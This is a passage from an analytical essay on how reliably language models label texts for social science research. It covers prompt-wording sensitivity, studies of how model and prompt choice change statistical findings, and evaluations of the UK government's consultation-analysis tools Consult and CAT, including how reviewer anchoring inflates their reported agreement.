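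alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

As with kappa, the same amount of disagreement lowers the score more when one answer is very common. Barrie and colleagues suggest looking into any prompt that scores below 0.8.

One version of the score measures stability within a prompt, using 30 runs of the original prompt on up to 500 texts. The other measures stability between prompts, using paraphrases from a program called PEGASUS, which generated ten at each of 25 temperatures from 0.1 to 5. As the temperature rises, the paraphrases become looser and eventually garbled. The sentence that sets the answer format is the same in every prompt.

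The tests covered two outcomes in each of six datasets: US senators' tweets, British party manifestos, New York Times articles, tweets about US politics, survey answers about the most important issue facing Britain, and profiles of American voters. The model was mainly GPT-3.5, so the figures are dated. Stability within a prompt was above 0.8 for most of the twelve outcomes. As expected, stability between prompts generally fell as the paraphrases became looser. More worryingly, for some outcomes it fell quickly even at low temperatures, where the paraphrases should still have made sense.

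The four least stable outcomes were the sentiment of all news articles, the sentiment of short news articles alone, a three-way label for attitudes to Donald Trump, and the votes of people whose profiles left out their party and ideology. The news prompt gave conflicting instructions because it specified a label of "positive or negative" but its fixed ending also offered neutral. GPT-4o mini, a newer model, was generally more stable on these outcomes, but not on the voter profiles, where no wording can make up for the missing information.

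These checks are cheap. The main analysis cost $158 for about 3.1 million classifications. A 2% sample would have cost about $3 and shown the basic pattern for most of the datasets.

Liu's simpler measure, Inter-Prompt Reliability, is the share of texts that two prompts label identically, averaged over all pairs of prompts. Liu also reports the standard deviation across pairs. Twenty prompts, ten formal and ten conversational, asked the model to sort 500 questions by the type of answer they call for, such as a person, a location, an "entity" or a "description". With GPT-4o mini, two prompts agreed on about 71% of the questions on average. The best prompt told the model to examine the question's meaning and identify the type of answer. The worst asked what kind of answer someone asking the question would expect. Neither explained what counts as an "entity" or a "description".

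In a second task, the models rated 1,200 political statements on six levels of truthfulness. Liu found almost no effect of wording here and concluded that tasks based on a model's factual knowledge are more stable. That conclusion is doubtful, because Liu used a different formula for ordered labels:

agreement = 1 − (difference between the two labels ÷ largest possible difference)

Under this formula, two prompts that differ by one level on every statement still get 80%, and two sets of random answers would get about 61%. When Liu counted only identical labels, pairs of prompts agreed on 46% to 71% of the statements, even though the prompts were about equally accurate on average.

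Liu recommends taking a majority vote over several prompts. On the question task, the majority votes of different groups of ten prompts agreed about 95% of the time. But the groups were drawn from only 20 prompts, so two random groups would share about five, and the figure probably overstates the gain.

### Rewording a rule and changing it

Some changes of wording should change the scores. McLaren, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Magic Words or Methodical Work?*, use a codebook that rates speeches in meetings of EU finance ministers from 1 (full approval of a proposal) to 5 (full disapproval). In one example, a speaker worries that a compromise would be unfair and supports a Dutch alternative, but would accept the compromise if there were no other way to agree. Here are two possible rules for such a speech:

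- If a speaker prefers one position but would accept another, score the preferred one.
- If a speaker prefers one position but would accept another, score the acceptable one.

The codebook uses the first rule, under which the speech scores 4. Under the second rule it would probably score 2 or 3. The rules differ by only one word, but the first measures what a country wants and the second measures what it will accept. The rule "Where a delegate names an ideal outcome and a fallback, rate the ideal" is worded quite differently from the first rule but means the same thing.

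The amount of text that changes therefore doesn't reliably show whether the rubric's meaning has changed. Someone who knows the subject has to compare the versions. This is a weakness of automatic paraphrasing, and Barrie and colleagues acknowledge that their program may drop a crucial word. They still prefer it as a default because researchers who write their own paraphrases may keep only the ones that work.

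Many experiments on "prompt design" mix the two kinds of change. Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways*, varied four features of a prompt: whether it defined the categories, whether it asked for a label or numerical scores, whether it asked for an explanation, and whether it was long or short. Crossing them gave 16 prompts. Three models used these prompts to label toxicity, sentiment, reactions to rumours and the framing of news headlines, producing 362,928 labels in all. (Sentiment had only eight prompts because no definitions were available.)

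Of the prompt variants, only the short one, with about half the words, was meant to keep all the content. In most cases, using it reduced either accuracy or the share of valid answers. Adding definitions, which changes the rubric, made ChatGPT more accurate. ChatGPT's accuracy on news framing varied by up to 14% across the prompts. Asking ChatGPT to explain its answers increased the number of texts it labeled neutral by 34%, which could easily distort an estimate based on those labels.

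The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Falcon-7B, all long outdated. Falcon gave a valid answer for 83% of the headlines when prompted for a label, but for only 19% when prompted for scores. Atreja and colleagues calculated accuracy from valid answers only, so their accuracy figures for different prompts are partly based on different texts. The published version, *What's in a Prompt?* (2025), added GPT-4o and still found that accuracy depended on the prompt.

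### What a full codebook changes

Çelebi and Penczynski separated content from presentation more carefully, using newer models. They took three codebooks that researchers had written for people classifying messages from economic experiments. One is for identifying promises. The other two, for a voting game and a coordination game, are for sorting messages by how many steps ahead a player is reasoning. Çelebi and Penczynski sent about 703,000 requests to four models: GPT 5.4, the smaller GPT 5.4-nano, and a large and a small version of the open model Qwen 3.5. Here is the accuracy of the strongest and the smallest models.

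| Task | Model | One-line description | Full codebook | Full codebook with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promises | GPT 5.4 | 73% | 74% | 88% |
| Promises | Qwen 3.5 9B | 64% | 63% | 79% |
| Reasoning, voting game | GPT 5.4 | 47% | 81% | 84% |
| Reasoning, voting game | Qwen 3.5 9B | 53% | 71% | 83% |
| Reasoning, coordination game | GPT 5.4 | 50% | 81% | 82% |
| Reasoning, coordination game | Qwen 3.5 9B | 39% | 64% | 68% |

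The codebook's definitions added little for promises because the models could already identify them reasonably well. The choice of model accounted for 98% of the explained variation in accuracy on promises, whereas the level of detail in the classification instructions accounted for 58% in the voting game. The 98% figure is a little misleading because the calculation left out the worked examples. Adding them to the full codebook raised GPT 5.4's accuracy on promises by 14 points, more than the 11-point gap between the best and worst models without them.

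Extra reasoning did not make up for content missing from the prompt. It reduced GPT 5.4's accuracy on the voting game by 11.5 points when the prompt gave only the one-line description, perhaps because the model arrived at its own definition. It made no significant difference to GPT 5.4 on any task when the prompt included the full codebook.

The researchers then changed the prompt's presentation, for example by removing headings or the sentence that told the model it was an expert. Accuracy changed significantly in 30 of 84 such comparisons with one-line descriptions, but in only 6 with the full codebook. Some of the remaining effects came from a sentence that named the type of game, which is arguably content rather than presentation.

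This is good evidence that a detailed rubric makes a model's average accuracy less sensitive to presentation, but it doesn't show that individual scores stay the same. The statistical test checks whether a new wording corrects more labels than it makes wrong, or the reverse. If a new wording corrects 50 labels out of 1,000 and makes 50 others wrong, one label in ten has changed, but accuracy is the same and the test detects no difference. Barrie and colleagues' score and Liu's would both detect these changes.

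The texts were also unusually easy, because the researchers kept only those on which two human coders had agreed. In the promise task, the coders' alpha was just 0.48 before they resolved their disagreements, so this filter probably removed many borderline messages, whose labels a small change in prompt wording is most likely to affect. Çelebi and Penczynski describe experimental messages as a best case, since players write about a fixed game with known rules, and they warn that many social science codebooks are closer to the study's one-line version.

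The optimists found that 100 rewritten prompts produced much the same ranking of political speeches. This is also consistent with the pattern described here, since a strong model can identify a familiar idea like populism from very little explanation.

### Techniques that help one model and harm another

McLaren and colleagues tested whether popular prompting advice works across models. They used six open models and four tasks: approval in ministers' speeches, references to climate harm in the European Parliament, the tone of economic news, and the topics of speeches in New Zealand's parliament. They kept the codebooks fixed and added either a sentence describing the model as an expert or an instruction to reason step by step.

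The effects were inconsistent. On the climate task, the expert sentence cut Llama 3.1's F1 from 0.57 to 0.23, while asking for step-by-step reasoning raised it to 0.64. The same instruction cut DeepSeek R1's F1 on economic news from 0.71 to 0.47. Worked examples helped some models and hurt others. McLaren and colleagues conclude that model, task and prompt interact so strongly that no general recipe exists, and that larger versions of a model are not reliably better.

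The swings for four sizes of DeepSeek R1 on economic news, where the only valid answers were positive and negative, are probably artefacts of how the researchers calculated F1.

| Size (billions of parameters) | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.68 | 70% |
| 14 | 0.07 | 69% |
| 32 | 0.18 | 72% |
| 70 | 0.74 | 74% |

A model choosing between two categories cannot be right 69% of the time and have an average F1 of 0.07. A few replies were probably invalid, such as "neutral", and the software counted each distinct invalid reply as an extra category with an F1 of zero. McLaren and colleagues gave every category equal weight, so a single invalid reply could reduce an F1 of 0.71 to 0.47 (0.71 × 2 ÷ 3). They report exactly this fall for step-by-step reasoning, and suggest that the reasoning may have made the model second-guess correct answers.

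Their largest gain from worked examples has a similar problem. DeepSeek R1's F1 on the climate task rose from 0.39 to 0.68, but its kappa with the human coders stayed at 0.64, which suggests that the examples mainly reduced invalid replies. Invalid replies are a nuisance, but researchers can count them and rerun those texts, which is much easier than fixing a model that misunderstands the rubric.

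The main conclusion still holds, but in a weaker form. By kappa, DeepSeek R1 came closest to the human coders on two tasks, and GPT OSS and Qwen 3 on one each, so no model was best on every task. Some of the gaps between models are tiny, and each condition had only one run at the model's default settings, which for most models meant a temperature of 0.8 or 1, so sampling variance could easily have changed the order.

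It still makes sense to settle the rubric first, then compare models on hand-coded texts, and test prompt techniques last, as they advise. They also warn, citing *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), that rewording the prompt can by itself make almost any hypothesis statistically significant.

### Repeating the run, today and months later

Repeating a run usually changes scores less than switching models does. Çelebi and Penczynski cite studies in which 8% to 12% of classifications changed over 30 to 50 runs of the same prompt, with more changes on harder tasks. A difference of a few points between two prompts, each run once, may therefore be only noise.

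Runs months apart can also differ because the provider may have changed the model. In 2024, Barrie, Palmer and Spirling repeated the same labelling tasks with the same models over several months. In a separate exercise, they repeated one task many times and averaged the answers. According to Timoneda and Vallejo Vera, the results of both exercises varied substantially, enough to affect estimates based on the labels and their statistical significance. The models are now old, so the size of the variation is no longer a guide to how much current models vary.

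Barrie, Palmer and Spirling also had crowd workers repeat the coding over several months. The workers' results varied less from round to round than those of every language model except a Llama model installed on the researchers' own computer, which varied even less.

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera object that the comparison was uneven because it used several models but only one pool of workers. They would compare several models with several pools, or with new research assistants each month. The objection is fair when applied to the claim that human coding is more robust than model coding in general. It matters less for the repeated rounds, which compare one model's variation over time with one pool's. The Llama result is more informative here, since it suggests that much of the instability came from how companies run and update their models.

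If a company withdraws a model, nobody can rerun the original analysis. Other researchers can only try a different model, which tests whether the finding is robust but not whether the original numbers were right. Çelebi and Penczynski think the practical loss is small. They gave the same messages to GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT 5.4, and each model agreed closely with the next, with an alpha of about 0.9 on promises and 0.84 to 0.88 on the voting game. They contrast this with the alpha of 0.48 between the two human coders of promises.

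That contrast is unfair to the human coders. Their 0.48 was measured before they resolved their disagreements, while the models apparently coded only the messages on which the two humans had agreed. The agreement between model generations is still reassuring for clear cases and fixed categories, but less so for numerical scales, where a newer model can score higher or lower overall, as in Sunkavalli's essay marks.

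Researchers who need to rerun an analysis years later can save a copy of an open model. Çelebi and Penczynski warn that even their largest open model was more sensitive to presentation than GPT 5.4, though their results show this mainly for one-line descriptions. With the full codebook, the large Qwen model was the only one of the four with no significant effects of formatting or framing, while GPT 5.4 had four. So with a detailed rubric, researchers may lose little or no robustness by choosing an open model.

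### A test that would settle the dispute

No published study has varied the detail of the rubric, the wording, the model and the run together on ordinary texts that include hard cases. Crainic and colleagues varied many such choices together, but only for simulated voters. A similar test for scoring could start with a one-line version and a full version of the same rubric. Ten people would each reword both versions, since Liu notes that prompts written by one person probably understate how much researchers' wordings differ. Before anyone saw the scores, experts would reject any rewording that changed the boundary between one score and another.

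With six current models, five runs and 500 texts, this would produce 300,000 scores (2 × 10 × 6 × 5 × 500), less than half as many as Çelebi and Penczynski collected. The texts should be a random sample of something like consultation replies. The sample should include replies that human coders disagree on, because Nakamura and colleagues found that models disagree most on such texts.

The key figure would be the share of scores that change between two wordings minus the share that change between two runs of one wording. If this difference is close to zero for strong models with the full rubric but large with the one-line version, the optimists are right about wording, and the alarming results mostly reflect vague rubrics. If the difference is still several percentage points with the full rubric, every margin of error should allow for the choice of wording. The researchers would also need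 to compare average scores and downstream estimates, in case the changes mostly go in one direction.

Ten groups of people should code the same texts, each using a different one of the ten wordings, to test whether wording affects people's codes too. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) point out in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* that researchers have largely assumed, without checking, that only models are sensitive to wording. If people's codes shift just as much, going back to human coding would not remove this sensitivity.

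## How often the choice of model or prompt changes a finding

A finding based on a model's labels may survive even if a new prompt changes one label in ten. The largest test of how often findings survive is *Large Language Model Hacking*, by Joachim Baumann and colleagues. They took 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies, gave each task to 18 models with five to seven prompts, and used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. They use "hacking" to mean any wrong conclusion caused by the choice of model or prompt, including honest mistakes. The figures here come from the paper's October 2025 revision.

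All 18 models are now out of date. The strongest was GPT-4o, and most of the others were open models from the Llama 3, Qwen and Gemma 3 families. The researchers limited answers to 20 tokens, so the models could not reason at length before answering.

### What counted as a wrong conclusion

Each hypothesis compares two groups of texts. One might be that Conservative manifestos contain a larger share of right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. Baumann and colleagues tested each hypothesis with the human labels and again with each set of model labels. They treated the human result as correct and checked whether the model labels led to the same conclusion at the usual 5% significance level.

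Just under half of the comparisons used facts recorded in the original data, such as the author's gender or party. The researchers generated the rest automatically by splitting the texts by length, by the presence of a common word, or at random. They did not retest the findings of the 21 studies, so the error rates they report do not show how many published findings are wrong.

These invented examples illustrate the four kinds of error. In them, a grant funder compares 1,000 summaries from large institutions with 1,000 from small ones. Each cell gives the share of each group's summaries that promise a public benefit, with large institutions first.

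| Error | Human codes | Model's labels | What the funder reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive (Type I) | 25%, 24% | 29%, 24% | A gap that the human codes do not support |
| False negative (Type II) | 30%, 24% | 26%, 24% | No clear gap, although there is one |
| Wrong sign (Type S) | 30%, 24% | 24%, 30% | A gap in the wrong direction |
| Exaggerated effect (Type M) | 30%, 24% | 36%, 24% | A gap twice as large as the real one |

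The study's measure of the fourth error also includes effects that are too small. The overall rate of wrong conclusions does not include this error.

### How often the conclusions were wrong

These are the results for four of the models and for labels assigned at random. The last column is the average error in the size of an effect when the model's labels gave the right conclusion.

| Labels from | False positives | False negatives | Wrong sign | Overall risk | Error in size |
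|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29% | 37% | 7% | 37% | 48% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% | 77% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% | – |

The smallest models were barely better than random labels overall, and they reversed real effects far more often. Larger models missed and reversed fewer effects, but their false-positive rates were hardly lower. All 18 models had false-positive rates between 26% and 33%.

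The overall risk is not simply the share of hypotheses that went wrong. The formula is:

overall risk = (false positives + false negatives + wrong signs) ÷ 2

The false-positive rate applies to hypotheses where the human labels show no significant difference, and the other two rates apply where they do show one. GPT-4o's 31% is therefore the error rate to expect if half of the hypotheses researchers test are true. The fit statistics of the paper's regression on 1.4 million comparisons imply that about 18% of those comparisons led to a wrong conclusion. The main figure is probably higher because it gives equal weight to every task, and to hypotheses with and without a real difference.

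That regression used the task, the model, its accuracy, the type of prompt and the statistical result to predict which conclusions would be wrong. It was right 83% of the time, compared with about 82% for always guessing that the conclusion was correct. Researchers therefore cannot easily tell which of their findings are at risk.

The clearest warning sign that a model's labels may change a finding is a result close to the significance threshold. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the groups were really the same, and researchers usually call a result significant if it is below 0.05. When the human labels gave a p-value just above 0.05, the models' labels made the difference significant close to 70% of the time. Some of these changes are unavoidable, because a few different labels can move a p-value from 0.06 to 0.04. Baumann and colleagues found that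 the estimates from the two sets of labels differed significantly from each other in only 58% to 66% of the wrong conclusions, so many of the others could be small differences that happened to cross the threshold. Larger effects were safer, but the models' labels sometimes hid or reversed even strong ones.

The risk also varied by task, from 5% for detecting humour to more than 65% for judging factuality or political ideology with some models. More accurate labels usually lowered the risk, which was typically above 40% when F1 was below 0.5. But in one case, on essays that British children wrote in 1969, the risk was 50% even with an F1 of 0.93.

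One possible explanation is that the study weighted F1 by how common each category was, so the score can be high even when a model fails completely on a rare category. If 5% of texts belong to a category and the model never assigns it, the weighted F1 is still about 0.93. The model produces no false positives but misses every real difference, so the formula gives a risk of exactly 50%.

Accuracy is also a poor guide when errors are more common in one group than in the other, as with the polished grant summaries. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated 10,000 patient records to estimate how much a new drug raised the risk of a side effect. The true effect was 1.0 on the log-odds scale.

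| Labels | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Miss more side effects in treated patients | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Miss more side effects in untreated patients | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate of the three sets of labels gave the best estimate of the drug's risk. The other two sets were almost as accurate as each other, but one greatly understated the risk and the other overstated it.

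### Choosing a model and prompt to get a result

Baumann and colleagues found that a researcher looking for a model and prompt that give a convenient result would nearly always find them. When the human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference in 94% of cases. When there was a real difference, at least one combination hid it in 98% of cases and reversed it in 68%. Even with only the seven best models, a researcher could create a false effect in 70% of cases and hide a real one in 68%.

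Their summary says that "a handful of prompt paraphrases" is enough to do this, but the 94% figure also depends on choosing among 18 models. With five prompts each, a researcher has 90 combinations to try. The prompt alone can still change a result considerably. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) reports that the open model Mistral coded between 37% and 54% of texts as opposed to abortion, depending on the prompt. Every prompt gave a figure below the 67.5% in the reference labels.

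Baumann and colleagues recommend registering models and prompts in advance and reporting all the results. Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026) give similar advice in *Making Uncertainty Visible*. But a researcher can run an existing model in private, find a prompt that gives the result they want and then register it.

To reduce this problem, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* that researchers register their analysis and then run it on the next suitable model that a company releases, which they could not have tried beforehand. Between August 2025 and May 2026, the average wait for such a model would have been about two weeks.

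They tested the idea on 20 models, including GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, with 11 combinations of prompts and settings. They used two questions with no real effect to find: how many of 100 peer reviews from 2020 were AI-generated, and whether people ate fewer calories on the second of two days. False results failed to carry over to the next model 74% of the time on the first question and 73% on the second.

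The 73% figure is weak evidence. Thomas and colleagues counted a false result whenever a model picked the second day in at least 53% of its valid answers. With 100 pairs of days, coin tosses would reach that threshold 31% of the time, and a statistically significant result requires 59%. Only 2 of their 184 usable results reached 59%. Most of the supposed false effects were therefore probably due to chance, and such effects would seldom recur in the next model anyway. The proposal is still sensible because it prevents researchers from searching for a convenient prompt on the model that produces the final result.

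### What human coding gained and what correction cost

Baumann and colleagues compared 21 ways of using human codes to prevent accidental errors. People coded a random set of texts, the texts on which the model reported least confidence, or the texts that another program predicted the model would mislabel. The researchers then used the human codes alone, substituted them for the model's labels on the same texts, or used them to correct the estimate. For the last two options, which also relied on a model's labels, they picked a model at random, always used GPT-4o, or chose the model that best matched the human codes. This gave 3 methods that based the estimate on human codes alone and 18 that also used a model's labels.

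The results depended heavily on how the human codes were used and little on how the texts were selected. Substituting human codes for some of the model's labels still left a false positive rate of 30% to 38%. Confidence-driven inference, a correction method, lowered this to the intended 5% with only 100 human codes. However, corrected analyses missed real effects more often than simple substitution did, by up to 60 percentage points. Choosing the model that best matched the human codes reduced the overall risk by about 4 points compared with always using GPT-4o.

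On average, discarding the models' labels worked best. Using only 1,000 human labels gave an overall risk of about 20%, compared with 31% to 50% for uncorrected model labels.

This seems to conflict with the test on congressional bills, where Ludwig and colleagues got more accurate estimates by combining human codes with a model's labels. One likely reason is that many of the models here were much weaker, so their labels added little precision.

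The design also favoured human coding. The datasets had at most about 10,000 texts, so the 1,000 human codes could cover as much as 70% of a dataset. In those cases, the analysis using only human codes nearly repeated the analysis that defined the right answer. A researcher with 1,000 codes and 500,000 texts would probably gain more from a good model.

The first version of the paper, in September 2025, described correction as largely ineffective. The revision states that correction can restore valid inference, which is fairer, since a wide margin of error is appropriate when there are few human codes. Its table of advice still gives risks of 27% and 47% where the main results have 31% and 50%, so readers may find either pair quoted.

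### Whether stronger models remove the problem

Larger models had a lower overall risk, but the gains shrank as size increased. In the Llama 3 family, the risk fell from 50% at 1 billion parameters to 37% at 8 billion and 32% at 70 billion. Newer models were not always better than older ones of the same size. Qwen3-32B had a risk of 35%, compared with 32% for Qwen2.5-32B. Baumann and colleagues found no evidence that the risk would disappear. That conclusion is fair for the models they tested, but it is a poor basis for predicting how today's reasoning models would do.

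The tests from 2026 are smaller, and some used older models. Yang and Wang rescored the texts from two published studies with eight downloadable models, including Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. The first study was a trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 American schoolchildren, in which human markers' scores showed an effect of 0.44 on pupils' argumentative writing about social studies. Scores from all eight models also showed a significant positive effect, but a smaller one, from 0.19 to 0.35. The model that agreed best with the human markers did not give the estimate closest to theirs.

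The second study found that Russian state television mentioned Russian officials more often in good economic news than in bad. Two of the eight models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B, gave the opposite result. This is a more serious failure than any in the earnings-call study, where the choice of model never reversed a significant finding. But pairs of coders, human or model, disagreed on 29% to 66% of the news items, which suggests both that the category was unclear and that some models were weak.

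In a related test, *Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026) had models write code to prepare survey data. Regressions on the data from the best model, Gemma 4 31B, matched the correct results exactly. The worst model, Ministral 3 14B, produced plausible data with hidden errors that reversed the sign of one coefficient. Choosing a better model solved the problem in this test, but preparing data has clearer right answers than judging the tone of a speech.

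Some results for the strongest models are also encouraging. In the peer-review test by Thomas and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly labelled up to 13% of the 2020 reviews as AI-generated when it processed them in batches, while none of the five newest models mislabelled more than 2% in any usable run. Nakamura and colleagues found that recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with trained coders about as closely as the coders agreed with each other. However, they mainly compared labels, and labels with similar levels of agreement can still lead to different regression results. On the earnings calls, newer models agreed much more closely on one of three measures but only slightly more on the other two.

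Current frontier models would probably do better than 31% on the original test, but nobody knows by how much. If they were tested, the false-positive rate would be the most informative result, because it barely improved between the weakest and strongest of the 18 models.

### When the human labels may be wrong

The error rates in *Large Language Model Hacking* depend on the human labels being right. In 14 of the 37 tasks, each text had a single label, so the researchers could not check whether a second coder would have agreed. In the two politeness tasks, several people coded each text, but their agreement was low (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.26 and 0.38). For tweets by politicians, the correct label was a fact from outside the text, apparently the politician's party. A short tweet may not reveal that, so a model could interpret the tweet correctly and still get the label wrong.

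Some of the labels came from crowd workers, as did those in the Russian television study. Nakamura and colleagues had 165 crowd workers code the same texts as their models and trained coders, and the crowd workers agreed with the trained coders much less than the models did. The model may therefore have been right in some of the disagreements that count as model errors.

Baumann and colleagues checked whether chance differences in the human results affected their figures. In that check, GPT-4o's false-positive rate was about 12 points higher and its other error rates were lower, so the overall risk was much the same. The check still assumed that every human label was correct.

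Imperfect labels could make the reported risk too high or too low. The researchers removed texts on which coders disagreed, so ordinary datasets may be harder for models than theirs. Label errors matter less for the finding about deliberate selection, because a researcher who can get different conclusions from the same texts can choose between them regardless of which is correct.

The study also lacks a human comparison. When Baranski and colleagues replaced the original coders of economic experiments with new ones, 3 of 12 results changed in statistical significance. If replacing human coders often changes significance, part of the 31% is due to the fragility of such findings rather than a weakness of language models.

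To settle this, two independent teams of trained coders could label the same texts, including ambiguous ones, as current models that are given time to reason. Researchers would then test hypotheses from published studies and compare how often a conclusion changes between the two teams with how often it changes between a team and a model. Similar rates would suggest that unclear texts and codebooks cause most of the remaining changes, while a clearly higher rate for the models would point to the models' own errors. Researchers should also build a known effect into some of the texts, because the two teams could share a bias. The models would cost less than the coders, since the original study spent only about $520 on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

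## Whether human coders are the right standard: public consultations in the UK

When trained coders disagree about a text, a model cannot match all of them, so it is hard to say how good its labels need to be. Optimists say a model only has to agree with people as closely as people agree with each other. The UK government has applied that test to two tools that sort responses to public consultations, in which it asks people what they think of a planned policy. Some consultations receive more than 100,000 responses. One tool, Consult, comes from the Incubator for AI, a team of government engineers. The other, the Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT), comes from the Department for Transport and the Alan Turing Institute, which researches AI and data science.

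### How the two tools work

Both tools draw up a list of themes for each question, let people revise it, and then decide which themes each response mentions.

*Consult*, a transparency record that the science department (DSIT) published in May 2025, lists the steps. A model adds background to the consultation question and labels each response as for or against the proposal. It then lists the topics in each batch of responses, merges the lists and rewords the topics neutrally. For a consultation on advertising unhealthy food, the topics might include "freedom of choice" and "making healthy food cheaper". After the policy team edits the list, the model goes through each response again, picks every topic that applies and gives a reason. The record names only one model, the now outdated GPT-4o, and doesn't describe any vote among models.

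CAT uses several of Google's Gemini models. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) explains that several model calls each process all the responses in a different random order and generate themes, and further prompts merge the duplicates. Staff then read a random sample of responses and drop, reword, split or add themes. Finally, CAT assigns a theme to a response only if a majority of the models select it. The models all come from one company, so they may make the same mistakes.

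Human review of the themes matters because no responses can be assigned to a theme that is missing from the list, however good the mapping is. Without human help, CAT found 124 of the 165 themes that people had identified in 11 test questions. The choice of model also matters, since 20 models found between 46% and 80% of the human themes in a 2024 test by Francis and colleagues, cited by the Department for Transport.

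For 5,000 responses and 15 themes that each appear in at least 5% of them, CAT's guidance recommends that staff read 120 responses. This is enough for common themes, but a point that 1% of people raise has a 30% chance (0.99¹²⁰) of being missed. CAT separately lists rare points that may matter for policy, and staff review those too.

### What the evaluations measured

The evaluations compare the themes the tool and a person assigned to each response. If Consult assigns theme A and the reviewer assigns A and C, Consult's precision is 1, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.67. The evaluators average the F1 scores over all the responses. For Consult, they also report how often the two sets of themes were identical.

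| Evaluation | Tool and person, F1 | Tool and person, identical | Two people, F1 | Two people, identical | Reviewers saw the tool's answer first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consult, Scotland | 0.76 | 60% | – | – | Yes |
| Consult, water | 0.79 and 0.82 | 64–69% | 0.74 | 55% | Yes |
| Consult, benefits | 0.82 | 73% | 0.71 | 65% | Yes |
| CAT, live consultations | 0.93 | – | – | – | Yes |
| CAT, blind test | 0.75 | – | – | – | No |

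The Scottish consultation was about cosmetic procedures such as fillers. Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, report that six reviewers divided the responses among themselves, so nobody could measure how well they agreed. In an earlier test of Consult, two reviewers had an F1 of 0.81 with each other and chose identical themes 62% of the time. Consult's Scottish results were slightly lower on both measures, though the texts were different.

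The largest evaluation covered a Department for Work and Pensions consultation on disability benefits. According to the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses to 17 questions. The headline scores, 0.82 for Consult and 0.71 between people, come from different phases. Pairs of reviewers checked 17,000 responses in the first phase, and single reviewers checked 70,738 in the second. Policy experts gave more feedback on the themes between the phases. If the feedback made the themes clearer, two reviewers would probably have agreed more closely in the second phase.

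In the same evaluation, Consult's F1 on responses from a campaign website differed greatly between phases. In the first phase, it was about 0.46 and 0.42 with the two reviewers, slightly below the reviewers' 0.48 with each other. In the second phase, it was 0.86. Comparing 0.86 with 0.48 would make Consult look far better than the reviewers, although it did slightly worse than them when all three labelled the same responses. The main result for the consultation relies on the same kind of comparison.

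### What the 83% and 55% compare

The most widely publicised figures come from the Independent Water Commission, which reviewed the regulation of water companies in England and Wales. The UK government's press release *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* says that Consult agreed with "one or both" of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. The incubator's *Insights* page confirms that the 83% is the share of responses on which at least one reviewer chose exactly the same themes as Consult.

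Consult had two chances to find a match on each response, but the groups had only one. In this invented example, each response has a single theme.

| Response | Group 1 | Group 2 | Consult |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cost | Cost | Cost |
| 2 | Safety | Safety | Safety |
| 3 | Cost | Cost | Safety |
| 4 | Cost | Safety | Cost |
| 5 | Safety | Cost | Cost |

Any two columns match on three of the five responses, or 60%, so Consult is as consistent with the groups as they are with each other. Consult matches at least one group on four of the five, or 80%, but each human group also matches at least one of the other two columns on four of the five.

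The published figures for the water consultation allow a fairer comparison. Consult matched one group on 64% of responses, the other on 69% and at least one on 83%, so it matched both on 50% (64 + 69 − 83). The groups matched each other on 55%, so on 5% of responses they agreed with each other but not with Consult. If each group were also scored on matching at least one of the other two coders, the first group would score 69% (64 + 5) and the second 74% (69 + 5). Consult's lead would then be 9 to 14 points instead of 28. The simplest comparison is between Consult's agreement with each group (64% and 69%) and the groups' agreement with each other (55%). That result is good for Consult, but less impressive than it looks in the press release.

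### Reviewers who start from the model's answer

Even that smaller lead may not be real, because reviewers saw each response with Consult's themes already ticked and changed the ticks if they disagreed. People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. A reviewer who would have chosen different themes from scratch may leave Consult's in place because they look reasonable.

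Anchoring raises agreement between two reviewers as well, since both start from the same answer, but it raises their agreement with Consult more. Suppose that Consult and two reviewers would each match either of the others on 61% of responses if they all worked separately. Now suppose that each reviewer accepts Consult's themes on a random 30% of responses without really judging them:

Consult and a reviewer: 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.61 = 73%

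two reviewers: 0.30² + (1 − 0.30²) × 0.61 = 65%

These are the two percentages from the benefits consultation, so anchoring could produce Consult's whole lead even if Consult were no better than a person. The calculation does not prove that this happened, and the reviewers clearly did some checking, since they changed the themes of 27% of responses and spent longer on longer ones. But when every reviewer sees the model's answer first, the results cannot show whether they accepted it because it was better or because it influenced their judgment.

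CAT's evaluation included a blind test and live consultations. In the blind test, people coded about 9,100 responses without seeing CAT's answers, and CAT's F1 was 0.75 and its kappa was 0.71. In the live consultations, researchers corrected CAT's answers for 720 responses, and its F1 was 0.93 and its kappa was 0.91. The Department for Transport acknowledges that seeing CAT's answers may have anchored the researchers' judgements in the live consultations.

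The largest change was in precision. On average, blind coders chose 71% of the themes that CAT assigned to a response, while researchers who saw CAT's answers kept 96%. The questions and coders were different, and CAT may have done better on the live consultations. Still, people seem much more willing to accept an extra theme than to add it themselves, so the 0.75 is the better guide to how well CAT reproduces independent human coding.

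### Which people the tools match

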